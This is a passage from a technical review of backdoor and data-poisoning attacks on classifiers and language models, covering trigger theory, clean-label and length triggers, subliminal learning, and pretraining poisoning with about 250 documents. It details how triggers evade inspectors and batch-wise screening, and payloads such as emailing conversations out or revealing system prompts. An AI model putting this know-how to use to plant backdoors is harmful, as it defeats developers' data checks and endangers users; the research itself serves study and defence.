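| Clean target | 1/2 | (−S, 0) | −1 |
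| Poisoned | q/2 | (S, A) | −1 |

S is how far each class lies from the midpoint, and A is the strength of the trigger, both in units of the noise. The model is a single quadratic neuron:

f = w₁s + w₂t + (β/2)t² + c

The model predicts the source class if f is positive and the target class if f is negative. Training adjusts w₁, w₂, β and c to minimise the average squared difference between f and the label.

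Without poison, t is pure noise. The average of t² is 1 in both classes, so it gives no information about the label and training sets β to zero. In the poisoned cloud, however, the average of t² is 1 + A², and every point there has label −1. A negative β now reduces the error, because it lowers f where t² is large. When q is small, the solution is approximately

w₂ = −qKA and β = −qKA², where K = (1 + 2S²)/(2 + 2S²)

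Poisoning adds a term that responds to the trigger and was absent from the clean model. A triggered point has t close to A, so the linear term changes f by −qKA² and the quadratic term changes it by −qKA⁴/2. For a trigger of strength A = 5, the quadratic term's effect is 12.5 times the linear term's. When these changes are large, the approximation overstates them, while the exact solution levels off.

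With S = 1.5, A = 5 and 1% of the source class poisoned, the exact formulas give an attack success rate of roughly 68%. Without the quadratic term, the rate is about 14%. With no poison, the model would still misclassify about 7% of these points.

The quadratic term also responds to a shift of −A, because squaring removes the sign. This symmetry is specific to this model, and a ReLU neuron could respond to a shift in only one direction.

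### What feature learning changes

The neuron can detect the trigger only if the direction it squares overlaps with the trigger. If that direction is random and training never changes it, the typical overlap for data with d dimensions is 1/√d of the maximum, or 1/28 for a 784-pixel MNIST image. The quadratic term then contributes almost nothing, and the model is effectively linear. Theorists call this lazy training, in which the internal representation stays fixed and only the final read-out changes. In feature learning, the representation changes too, so the neuron's direction can turn towards the trigger.

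The two regimes differ in how strong a trigger the attacker needs. To keep the attack success rate fixed while q becomes very small, qA² has to stay constant in the linear model, and qA⁴ in the model with feature learning. This gives

- without feature learning, A proportional to q^(−1/2)
- with feature learning, A proportional to q^(−1/4)

An attacker who uses 100 times fewer poisoned examples therefore needs a trigger 10 times stronger in a lazy model, but only about 3.2 times stronger in one that learns features. The maximum success rate is the same in both regimes, about 98.5% for S = 1.5 and a small q. Noise keeps the rest of the triggered points on the source side however strong the trigger is.

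Seddik and Seddik assume that feature learning finds the direction with the most overlap. They checked this by training all the weights with gradient descent, with 10% of the source class poisoned. The learned direction had 95% of the maximum overlap at A = 4 and 64% at A = 16, so the assumption is rough for strong triggers. They also assume only two classes with equally shaped noise, unlimited data, and a trigger that is equally strong in training and at test.

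To test more realistic data, they used handwritten 3s and 8s from MNIST, pullovers and coats from a similar set of clothing pictures, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. They say they estimated the averages and covariances of these classes and drew 10,000 training points from Gaussian distributions with the same values, so the results are about Gaussian imitations of the images. The exponents were close to −1/4 and −1/2 for poison fractions from 1% to 36%. Only the theory covers the far smaller fractions that a stealthy attacker would want.

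With a poison fraction of 1% and a trigger of strength 1, before rescaling, the attack succeeded on 97% of digits with feature learning and 15% without. On ships and birds, it succeeded on 53% with feature learning and 33% without, and raising the trigger strength to 3 changed these rates to 97% and 28%. But the two digit models also differed in clean accuracy (97% and 85%), which should be equal under the theory, so the difference in attack success may not come entirely from the trigger term. In a separate experiment, Seddik and Seddik trained a neural network in both regimes, and feature learning again let the attack succeed with a weaker trigger at every poison fraction.

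### Why clean accuracy hardly changes

The new term (β/2)t² acts mostly as a constant on clean points, because their t² averages 1, and training adjusts c to compensate. This still leaves f shifted by about −q, which moves the decision boundary slightly towards the source class.

This shift makes the model slightly worse on the source class and slightly better on the target class. To first order in q, the two changes cancel, so average clean accuracy changes only at order q². With S = 1.5 and q = 1%, the formula gives a loss of about 0.3 percentage points on the source class and an equal gain on the target class. A user who checks each class separately could in principle notice this, as with the speed-limit signs in BadNets, but a change this small is easy to miss.

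### When a stronger trigger works less well

In the quadratic-neuron model, a stronger trigger always helps the attacker. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict this, reporting that attack success rose to a peak and then fell as the trigger in the training data got stronger.

They studied linear classifiers such as logistic regression, also on two Gaussian clouds, and kept the trigger's strength fixed at test time. This is realistic for physical triggers, because an attacker can make the trigger as bright as they like in the training images, but the size of a sticker on a real stop sign is limited.

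The explanation is that a classifier needs only a small weight to detect a very strong trigger. Suppose the poisoned examples need a push of 1 to end up on the target side. A trigger of strength 2 needs a weight of 0.5 for this, while a trigger of strength 20 needs only 0.05. If the sticker used at test always has strength 2, it gets a push of 1 from the first classifier and 0.1 from the other. Very weak training triggers don't work well either, because they leave little trace in the weights. For squared loss, Flynn and colleagues showed that the weight along the trigger has the form

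aA/(b + cA²)

where a, b and c are positive numbers that don't depend on the training strength A. This rises at first, peaks at A = √(b/c), and then falls roughly as 1/A. They also proved that a finite peak exists for other common losses, including the logistic.

The two papers are compatible, because Seddik and Seddik increase the trigger's strength in training and at test time together. The trigger weight in their linear model also rises and then falls, but they multiply it by a test trigger that keeps growing. The next table applies their formula with 5% of the source class poisoned. It shows the push towards the target class as a percentage of the limit it approaches when both strengths increase together.

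| Training strength A | Push if the test trigger has strength A (%) | Push if the test trigger has strength 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 18 | 18 |
| 6 | 47 | 24 |
| 12 | 78 | 20 |
| 24 | 94 | 12 |

The quadratic term follows the same pattern because β eventually shrinks as 1/A². Which result applies depends on whether the attacker can use the full training trigger when activating the backdoor.

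Flynn and colleagues also found that clean accuracy rises with the strength of the training trigger. If the trigger is weak, the poisoned examples look like mislabelled members of the source class and disturb the weights that separate the classes. With a stronger trigger, the classifier can fit them using the trigger weight instead. In their theory, this noticeably improves accuracy only when data are limited. That was the case in the CIFAR-10 experiment, where noise from limited data made up about 20% of the variance in the classifier's output. Seddik and Seddik assume unlimited data, so their model cannot show this effect.

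The best trigger directions are those where clean data vary least. A large weight in such a direction adds little noise to the outputs for clean inputs, so training does little to keep it small. The always-dark corner of an MNIST image is an extreme case. Seddik and Seddik's formula also implies that low-variance directions are better, although they write that high-variance directions make more efficient triggers. The formula divides the size of the trigger by the standard deviation of the data in that direction, so a shift of 0.5 has strength 5 where the standard deviation is 0.1 and strength 0.5 where it is 1.

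Flynn and colleagues' mathematics covers only linear classifiers trained on two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, with triggers nearly at right angles to the class difference. To test whether the results extend further, they trained ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-10 classes, with a 2 × 2-pixel trigger on 5% of the images, and averaged 25 runs. Clean accuracy rose with the training strength, while attack success peaked and then declined. Among other triggers, those in low-variance directions again worked best. These results are encouraging, but they come from one network on a two-class problem.

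### Room for a second rule

These models show how training finds a trigger rule. A more basic condition is that the network can fit such a rule without performing worse on ordinary inputs. In *BadNets*, this was possible because the trigger used pixels that the clean digits never used. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) formalises this idea with a quantity called memorisation capacity.

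The memorisation capacity of a family of classifiers is defined relative to a true classifier h, which labels all ordinary inputs correctly. It is the largest number k of non-overlapping sets of inputs, all of which practically never occur in ordinary data, that the family can label in every possible way. For each way of assigning one label per set, some classifier in the family must produce those labels and still agree with h on ordinary inputs. To study backdoors, Manoj and Blum consider only sets that an attacker can produce by applying an allowed trigger to inputs from the source class.

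They proved that a backdoor attack can succeed, in their setting, if and only if this capacity is at least 1. If the capacity is k, the attacker can plant k backdoors at once. For linear classifiers on d-dimensional data that occupy only s dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s. For example, if 100 of the 784 pixels were dark in every clean image, the capacity would be at least 100. The attacker may not need to know which dimensions the clean data leave unused, because a random direction works as a trigger if d is large enough compared with s.

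The capacity can also be zero, as it is for linear classifiers with a boundary through the origin when the ordinary data fill a solid region around the origin. The attacker then cannot add a rule without moving the boundary, which changes the answer for some ordinary inputs. Unused flexibility can make the capacity positive even when the data fill the whole space. For example, classifiers on the line from 0 to 1 may be able to switch label up to 10 times when the true answer switches only 4 times. Memorising an extra point uses two switches, one on each side, so the 6 spare switches give a capacity of at least 3.

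In Manoj and Blum's theory, the number of poisoned examples the attacker needs doesn't grow with the amount of clean data, whereas in Seddik and Seddik the poisoned fraction of the data matters. The results differ because Manoj and Blum assume that some classifier in the family fits all the clean and poisoned examples perfectly and that training finds such a classifier. Training must then fit every poisoned example, however rare. In Seddik and Seddik's Gaussian mixture, the clouds overlap, so no perfect fit exists, and training balances errors on poisoned examples against errors on clean ones. Experiments on language models have found that the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant, which is closer to Manoj and Blum's result.

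Their theorem is about which classifiers exist and doesn't establish that gradient descent will find one. It also assumes two classes, correctly labelled clean data, and a trigger that leaves the true label unchanged. They calculated the capacity only for simple families of classifiers, and those results don't give the capacity of a deep network.

### Backdoors as ordinary features

None of the mechanisms described so far requires an attacker, so they can produce natural trojans as well as planted ones. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue on these grounds that a trigger is a feature like any other, and that nobody can distinguish it from other features without assumptions about the data.

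One of their examples uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They pasted pictures of hats onto some of the cats. Each altered image was a plausible picture of a cat in a hat, and its label was still correct. Models trained on these data were more likely to answer "cat" when someone added a hat to a picture of something else. In another example, they left the training data unchanged, and adding a tennis ball to a photograph was enough to make an ordinary ImageNet model answer "tennis ball".

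They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains cat ears" or "contains the trigger". Its strength is the change in a model's average output on examples with that feature when the training set gains one more such example. If g(k) is the average output after training on k examples with the feature, then

strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

One training photograph of a rare dog breed strongly affects how well the model recognises that breed, while one more picture with grass in it changes very little. An effective trigger must have a similarly strong effect per example, because a few poisoned examples have to raise the attack success rate from near zero to near 100%. Measuring this effect directly takes a lot of computation. For a red-square trigger added to 1% of CIFAR-10, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data.

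"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. It argues that if a natural feature were stronger, that feature would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one. This assumption makes sense for removing whatever an attacker could exploit, but it is less helpful for finding out whether anyone has tampered with the data, since a strong natural feature would look just as suspicious.

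Anti-Backdoor Learning makes a similar assumption, that the examples a network fits fastest are poisoned. When Zhu and colleagues ran it on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, it still isolated and unlearned some of the data, and accuracy was 70.4%, compared with 91.2% for ordinary training. Their own decoy shortcut, which doesn't set any examples aside, reached 90.4%.

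## How clean examples tie the behaviour to the trigger

Every poisoned example contains both the trigger and the task, so the examples fit two rules equally well. The model could produce the payload whenever the trigger appears, or whenever it performs the task. Clean examples of the same task, which contain neither the trigger nor the payload, fit only the first rule.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) used MNIST digits to show that clean examples can tie the behaviour to the trigger. They fine-tuned a small network on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the bottom right corner and the label 7. The training set also contained correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. The network mostly learned that digits from 0 to 4 are 7s. It classified 83.5% of them as 7 even without the patch, but only 9.8% of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with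 the patch. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, the network classified 60.5% of the patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7, and at most 0.3% of the unpatched ones. When they added more 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead, it classified only 6.2% of the patched ones as 7. Every run took the same number of training steps.

The clean digits rule out the competing explanation, so training has to use the patch to fit the poisoned labels. Clean examples that do this are called contrasting clean examples. As in the linear classifier from the previous section, the clean digits affect the trigger pixels' weights only indirectly.

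### Number lists that teach German

The same thing can happen when the poisoned examples don't visibly contain the payload. In subliminal learning, a language model picks up a trait from text that another copy of the same model wrote, even though the text has nothing to do with the trait. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael, whose name was the trigger. They kept only plain lists of integers, so no response contained a German word. They then fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these exchanges, without the instruction to use German.

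The fine-tuned model never answered ordinary questions in German, even when the prompt mentioned Michael. The researchers then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 others that the original model had written for users with other names or no name. After training on this mixture, the model answered in German on 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on 0% of control prompts, which had a different name or none. With a second open model, Gemma-3-4b-it, the rate on prompts that mentioned Michael rose from 0% to 98.7%.

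The extra training steps that come with adding data don't explain the result. Training on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for the same number of steps still gave 0%, and training on 100,000 poisoned lists gave at most 4%. The name was essential too. Removing all names from the data reduced the rate to 0% in each of nine settings, including some where it had been above 90%.

General instruction data didn't work as a substitute for clean number lists. When it replaced all the lists, the rate was 0%. When it replaced half, the rate fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers.

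More clean data doesn't help the attacker indefinitely. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones, a little under one per training batch, to learn anything. With 500 poisoned lists, increasing the clean ones from 50,000 to 200,000 lowered the highest rate in two runs from 16% to at most 2%.

### Bird names and reward hacking

The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. A dataset from Betley and colleagues (2025) contains requests to name a bird, answered with obsolete names from an 1838 book. Fine-tuning on it can make a model answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century. After fine-tuning on 600 of these examples, all with Michael as the user, Qwen3-8B answered Michael this way 8.1% of the time. When Clarke and colleagues added 20,000 examples with other users and current bird names, the rate rose to 71.9%, while the average for other users stayed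 at or below 6.1%.

These rates are probably too high, because a language model scored the answers leniently. The researchers checked by hand 220 of the Gemma answers it had marked positive and found a coherent persona in only 55.5%. Most of the others contained scattered archaic fragments, but these too appeared only for Michael.

They also tested a harmful payload, using examples of reward hacking, in which a model games the stated test instead of doing the task. The trigger was an inoculation prompt, an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour during training so that the model won't show it when nobody asks. The clean examples were the model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary assistant prompt. Every training set had 970 examples to keep the number of training steps constant.

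When Qwen3-8B was trained only on poisoned examples, 6.7% of its answers to general questions under the inoculation prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before this training. When only 20% of the examples were poisoned, the rate was 15.7% under the inoculation prompt and 4.5% under the assistant prompt. One misaligned answer said that a child who may have swallowed a button battery would be fine. The researchers reported the best of five epochs for each run, which raises the rates slightly, but by far less than the difference between 6.7% and 15.7%.

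Ordinary instruction data had a smaller effect in this experiment, giving 9.7% with one general dataset and 6.0% with maths problems. Similarity also mattered with the bird names. When 4% of the data was poisoned, clean examples with the modern names of the same birds gave Qwen3-8B a persona rate of 60.1%. Clean examples with names of other birds from the old book gave 39.8%, and with general instruction data the persona almost never appeared.

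Chen, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Textual Backdoor Attacks Can Be More Harmful via Two Simple Tricks*, had found a weaker effect of this kind in text classifiers. They poisoned 1% of the texts, using sentence structures and writing styles as triggers. Keeping the clean original of each poisoned text in the training set raised the attack success rate in 16 of 18 comparisons, in one case from 51.6% to 60.5%.

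### Dividing a behaviour between task and trigger

Clarke and colleagues explain their results with ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum to data while penalising large weights. Let θ be the amount of the trait in the poisoned examples. The model can produce it through a contribution from the task, b_task, and one from the trigger, b_trig. Leaving out random noise, training minimises

n_p(θ − b_task − b_trig)² + (a + q·n_c)·b_task² + c·b_trig²

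The first term is the error on the n_p poisoned examples, which contain both features. The n_c clean examples contain the task but not the trait, so any task contribution produces an error on them. The similarity of their task to the poisoned one is q, which ranges from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same kind of prompt. The penalties a and c keep the model close to its original state. A language model represents the kind of request and the format of the answer much more strongly than a single name, so attaching the trait to the task takes a smaller change in weights than attaching it to the name. The penalty a is therefore much smaller than c.

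In this expression, clean examples have the same effect as a heavier penalty on the task. At the minimum, (a + q·n_c)·b_task equals c·b_trig, so the feature with the lighter penalty gets the larger contribution. Both also equal n_p times the part of θ that remains unexplained. Solving these equations for L = b_trig/θ, the fraction of the trait that the model attaches to the trigger, gives

L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

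With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, c/n_p is 0.3. Without clean data, the last term is 1,500/50 = 30, so L is 1/31.3, or about 0.03. With 100,000 clean examples and q = 1, the last term falls to 0.015 and L rises to about 0.76.

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Similarity q | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0 | – | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.37 |
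| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.25 |

The researchers chose a and c for illustration, and L isn't a response rate, so the closeness of 0.76 to the measured 72.0% means nothing. The formula does reproduce the main pattern: adding similar clean data helps, while adding only poisoned examples doesn't, and having too few poisoned examples limits the effect however much clean data there is.

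Measurements inside two of the German models also fit the explanation. The researchers measured how far fine-tuning had moved the residual stream in the direction that an instruction to answer in German moves it. In a model trained only on poisoned lists, the shift in that direction was 100 units on prompts with Michael and 51 on control prompts, too little to change the language of the answers. In a model trained on the mixture, it was 600 units on prompts with Michael, while the overall shift on control prompts was almost at right angles to the German direction.

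The formula does not explain several results. Gemma learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 poisoned examples alone, and reached 100% with 200,000, although the formula predicts that poisoned examples alone are never enough. When a misaligned model wrote the number lists, 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean examples gave a misalignment rate of 70%, while 150,000 of each gave only 26%, although the formula predicts that more examples of both kinds always help.

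For a training set of fixed size, the formula also puts the peak at 50% poisoned when q = 1. The German rate peaked at 30% poisoned, or 35% in a repeat. To match those peaks, q would have to be only 0.2 or 0.3, although the clean and poisoned prompts differed in little except the name.

The formula also doesn't cover the choice of optimiser. Most of the experiments used AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight according to its recent gradients. Gemma never answered in German when trained with plain gradient descent on small batches, but did so 88–98% of the time with AdamW in the same setting. In the bird experiment, plain gradient descent produced the persona in 8.8% of answers to Michael and 10.1% of answers to control prompts, so the model learned a little of the trait but didn't connect it to the name. The researchers could not rule out that these runs had trained too little.

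### When clean data only narrows a behaviour

In most earlier work, the poisoned examples were enough to teach the behaviour. Clean data either made little difference, as in pretraining experiments, or only restricted when the behaviour appeared.

Attackers can use clean data in this way to make a trigger more exact. In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained a film-review classifier with a long sentence about going to the cinema as its trigger. The full sentence worked on 96.0% of reviews, but three fragments of it also worked, on 94.4%, 92.7% and 39.6%. People might well write such fragments in real reviews and expose the backdoor by accident. The remedy was to add negative examples, which contain part of the trigger but keep their correct label. These must come from every class, because if they all came from the target class,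 the fragment would itself become a trigger.

*Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) split a trigger into one word in the instruction and another in the input text. The attack needed seven kinds of negative example to cover the ways the words could appear alone or in the wrong place. With 3% of the data poisoned, one model produced the payload on every fully triggered input and on fewer than 2.1% of inputs with an incomplete or misplaced trigger.

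Personas can be tied to a trigger too. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 harmless examples and 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography. Those 90 examples all included the same unusual formatting instruction. The model adopted the persona only when a prompt contained that instruction. When they trained on the 90 examples alone, the persona also appeared without the instruction.

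The clean data doesn't have to resemble the poisoned data when the behaviour would otherwise spread everywhere. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, with a meaningless tag as the trigger, plus 30,000 general instruction examples. The model gave misaligned answers to 39–44% of questions with the tag and at most 3.6% without it. Training on bad financial advice alone makes the model misaligned in ordinary conversation, so clean examples of ordinary conversation can teach it to limit the behaviour to prompts with the tag. The German number lists didn't have this effect, which may be why instruction data didn't help in that case.

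Zhao, Wu and colleagues obtained a similar result in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) by penalising changes to the model's answers under its default prompt. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on risky financial advice with four different triggers. The penalty reduced the rate of misaligned answers without the trigger from 28–49% to 2–5%, while the rate with the trigger remained high, at 57–67% without the penalty and 60–69% with it. In separate experiments on reward hacking and on a habit of mentioning goblins, mixing the original model's answers into the training data confined the behaviour to the training prompt about as well as the penalty did.

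### Conditions that nobody planned

The trigger can also be an accidental feature of the bad data. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour on unrelated questions. One proposed remedy is to mix in harmless data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that this can leave the misalignment in place but limit it to prompts that resemble the bad examples.

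In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard test questions. When they changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. Fish was the feature that separated the harmful recipes from the harmless ones, although nobody had chosen it as a trigger.

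When GPT-4o was trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary chat data, its misalignment rate on standard questions stayed below 0.4%, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when it was instructed to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. Training on chat data after the insecure code, instead of mixing the two, reduced misalignment more. After 10,000 chat examples, the rate with the Python instruction was 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without it.

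An inoculation prompt can also become a condition for the behaviour. The researchers repeated the Hitler persona training with a system prompt about adopting an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler when given only the formatting instruction. Adding the inoculation prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. Some models also adopted the persona when instructed never to adopt unexpected characters. Testing only the exact training prompt could therefore miss other prompts that trigger the persona.

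### Screening data in separate batches

Developers who combine data from several sources might screen each batch by reading it, filtering it or fine-tuning a test model on it. Clarke and colleagues' results show how two batches could each pass this screening and still produce a backdoor when combined. A test model trained on the 5,000 German-derived lists would never answer in German, even if the tester knew to try the name Michael. A content filter would find only numbers, and the 100,000 clean lists are harmless.

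Training a model on a suspect batch alone is therefore not a worst-case test. A better test would train on the combined data or, if the rest of the data is unknown, mix the batch with clean examples of the same task in several proportions. The tester would still have to find the trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify a batch's source, such as its prompt template, before mixing, but they have not tested this.

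The language-model results come from fine-tuning two small models on data made for the purpose, nearly always with adapters, which train a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. It isn't known how often such combinations of triggered and clean examples occur by chance in large training sets. They could plausibly arise when a model is trained on the outputs of several specialised models. If one of the specialised models has an unwanted trait, its subject area could become the trigger, and the other models' outputs would supply the contrasting clean examples.

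## Ways of poisoning training data

What the attacker changed mostly determines how much someone screening a dataset could notice. Some poisoned examples are obviously mislabelled pictures with a white square in the corner, while others are ordinary text of a certain length.

### Wrong labels

In the simplest attack, the one BadNets used, the attacker adds a trigger to a training example and gives it a false label. Researchers call this a dirty-label attack and still use it as a standard test. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), for example, puts a white 3 × 3 square in the bottom right corner of 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images. It gives all of these images the same false label, so the network only has to detect nine bright pixels.

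A human inspector would keep seeing the same square on mislabelled images. At a poisoning rate of 5%, someone who looks at 100 random images has a 99.4% chance of seeing at least one poisoned image. According to Abbasi and colleagues, dirty-label poison is often the easiest kind for automatic filters to detect too.

### Correct labels

A clean-label attack changes only examples that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. Just putting the trigger on some pictures of birds labelled "bird" teaches the network little about the trigger, because it can recognise the birds without it. In the simple classifier from earlier, once the probability p of the correct label reaches 0.95, each picture pushes the trigger's weight by only 1 − p, or 0.05.

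Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, got around this by making the natural features harder to use. They altered the pictures with small adversarial changes or with an image-generating model, so that they looked plausible but were hard to classify. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains that in the adversarial version, the attacker moves each picture towards other classes and then adds the trigger. If this lowers p from 0.95 to 0.3, the push on the trigger's weight becomes 14 times as large, and the trigger becomes the easiest way to fit the label. An inspector would see correctly labelled pictures, perhaps slightly distorted, but could still spot the trigger if it was a visible patch.

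Other attacks keep the trigger out of the training data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* describes one that slightly changes target-class images until the network's internal features for them resemble those of images containing the trigger. A similar attack on text uses poisoned sentences that contain none of the trigger's words. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues optimised training text so that a language model learned responses to particular prompts, although the behaviour never appeared in the data. They wanted to let dataset owners find out whether someone had trained a model on their data.

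*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that clean-label attacks, which keep the labels correct, generally need a higher poisoning rate and still succeed less often. However, the attack in *Narcissus* (2022) worked with poisoned examples amounting to 0.5% of the target class and 0.05% of the training set, and the attacker needed to know only some representative examples of that class. In a set of 50,000 images, 0.05% is 25 images. Someone who checked 100 random images would have about a 5% chance of seeing a poisoned one, and its label would look right.

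### Triggers in images and text

The next table lists common triggers. The last column leaves out the label, which would look wrong in a dirty-label attack whatever the trigger.

| Trigger | What the network must detect | What an inspector would see |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A few pixels in a fixed place | The same small mark on many images |
| Blended pattern | A faint pattern across the whole image | A slight haze, or nothing |
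| Warping | Small shifts in edges and lines | A slightly distorted image |
| Input-specific pattern | A pattern that differs from image to image | Faint noise, or nothing |
| Rare word | One unusual token | A word that doesn't belong |
| Invisible character | One unusual token | Nothing, although a text search would find it |
| Sentence structure or style | Grammar or choice of words | A normal sentence, perhaps a stilted one |
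| Topic | The meaning of the text | Ordinary text about that topic |
| Length | How far the text extends | Ordinary text |

The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) covers many of these, including image patterns people can't see, tokens, whole sentences and writing styles.

A blended trigger mixes a fixed pattern t into the whole image x:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αt

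With α = 0.1, a pixel of brightness 0.5 becomes 0.55 where the pattern is white and 0.45 where it is black. A person may not notice these changes, but a network can add them up. Suppose the image has 32 × 32 greyscale pixels, the pattern is random black and white, and each pixel varies independently between images with a standard deviation of 0.25. A neuron could add the pixels where the pattern is white and subtract those where it is black. The trigger would shift the neuron's result by 1,024 × 0.05, or about 51, while the standard deviation of the result across clean images would be only about 8. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are not independent, so the numbers would differ, but a faint pattern can still be easy for a network to detect.

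In a warping attack, the attacker moves an image's pixels a short distance. This leaves no fixed pattern for the network to sum, so it must detect how the edges have shifted. For an input-specific trigger, the attacker typically uses a second network to compute a new pattern for each image. In the strictest version, a pattern made for one image doesn't work on another, so the backdoored network has to compare the pattern with the image.

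In text, a rare word works like an image patch, because it gives the network a distinct vector that hardly ever occurs in clean data. But such triggers are easily lost if the developer rewrites the data. Developers sometimes have a language model rewrite benchmark questions to produce new training data. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) compared how often four triggers survived this process in questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge: the formatting of the answer options, rare tokens, invisible characters, and questions about AI. The survival rates differed substantially. After training on rewritten data filtered for overlap with the benchmark, the attack success rate was 99.4% for parentheses around the answer options and 99.8% for the AI topic.

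Similarly, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that rewriting removed the poison from gibberish documents but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs.

### Input length as a trigger

A transformer must encode each token's position to tell word orders apart, so the network also has information about the text's length. *MetaBackdoor* uses this length as the trigger, which can be an exact number of tokens, a range, or a minimum. The attacker writes or collects texts that naturally have the right length and pairs them with the payload. In the basic attack, the payload is a wrong label, so the text itself contains nothing suspicious.

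On a news-sorting task, 90 poisoned examples gave an average attack success rate of 91.4%, with a spread of 8.5 points. The rate approached 100% when about 5% of the data was poisoned. All three versions of the trigger worked on more than 96% of inputs in four open models with roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters. These rates include articles that already belonged to the target class, so even an unpoisoned model had a success rate of 25%. In one model, clean accuracy fell from 91.7% to 91.0%. On MMLU, the success rate was 99.9%, but clean accuracy fell by about 5.6 points.

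The researchers also tested what the network was detecting. They gave texts of 30 to 60 tokens to a model whose trigger was a length of at least 90 tokens, and changed only the position numbers attached to the tokens. When they added 80 to every position, the model assigned 24.2% of the texts to the target class, the same rate as without a trigger. Multiplying every position by three raised this to 100%. Tripling the positions spreads a 30-token text over nearly the same distance as a 90-token one, so the network was responding to the distances between tokens. Padding the text with tokens that the model ignores had no effect.

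As with the partial pixel triggers earlier, the condition was imprecise. A backdoor meant for one exact length also activated on some inputs one token longer or shorter. Adding more clean examples near the boundary made the condition more precise but lowered the highest success rate.

Ordinary datasets also contain long texts with correct labels, which weakens triggers based on length. Adding 100 clean examples that met the length condition, rather than 20, reduced the exact-length trigger's success rate from 96.9% to 78.1%. The minimum-length trigger's success rate fell less, from 98.0% to 94.9%, because that trigger draws on examples of many lengths.

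A length trigger can also activate without anyone trying to use it, since a conversation gets longer with every message. *MetaBackdoor* demonstrates this, only as a proof of concept, with a model that tries to email the conversation to the attacker once the conversation passes the threshold. Another version of the backdoor makes the model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model. The poisoned examples contained only ten different system prompts, but the model learned to reveal new ones too. An inspector could notice this payload in the training data, because the answers recite the system prompt.

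### 250 pretraining documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents mattered, rather than their share of the training data. Earlier studies usually described attacks on pretraining by that share, for example 0.1%. This makes large models look hard to attack, since 0.1% of 260 billion training tokens is 260 million poisoned tokens.

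The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of data per parameter. This ratio, known as Chinchilla-optimal, comes from research on how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much data. For each of these eight combinations of size and data, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in training. They ran each setup three times, producing 72 models.

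Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then a gibberish payload of 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary. An inspector would recognise such a document immediately but would first have to find it among millions of others. The researchers chose this payload because they could measure it during pretraining. According to Anthropic's account of the work, many other payloads, such as vulnerable code, can be measured reliably only after fine-tuning.

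They measured success by the increase in perplexity after the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict. If every token is as unpredictable as a random choice from 200 options, the perplexity is 200. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase was over 200 by the end of training for every model size.

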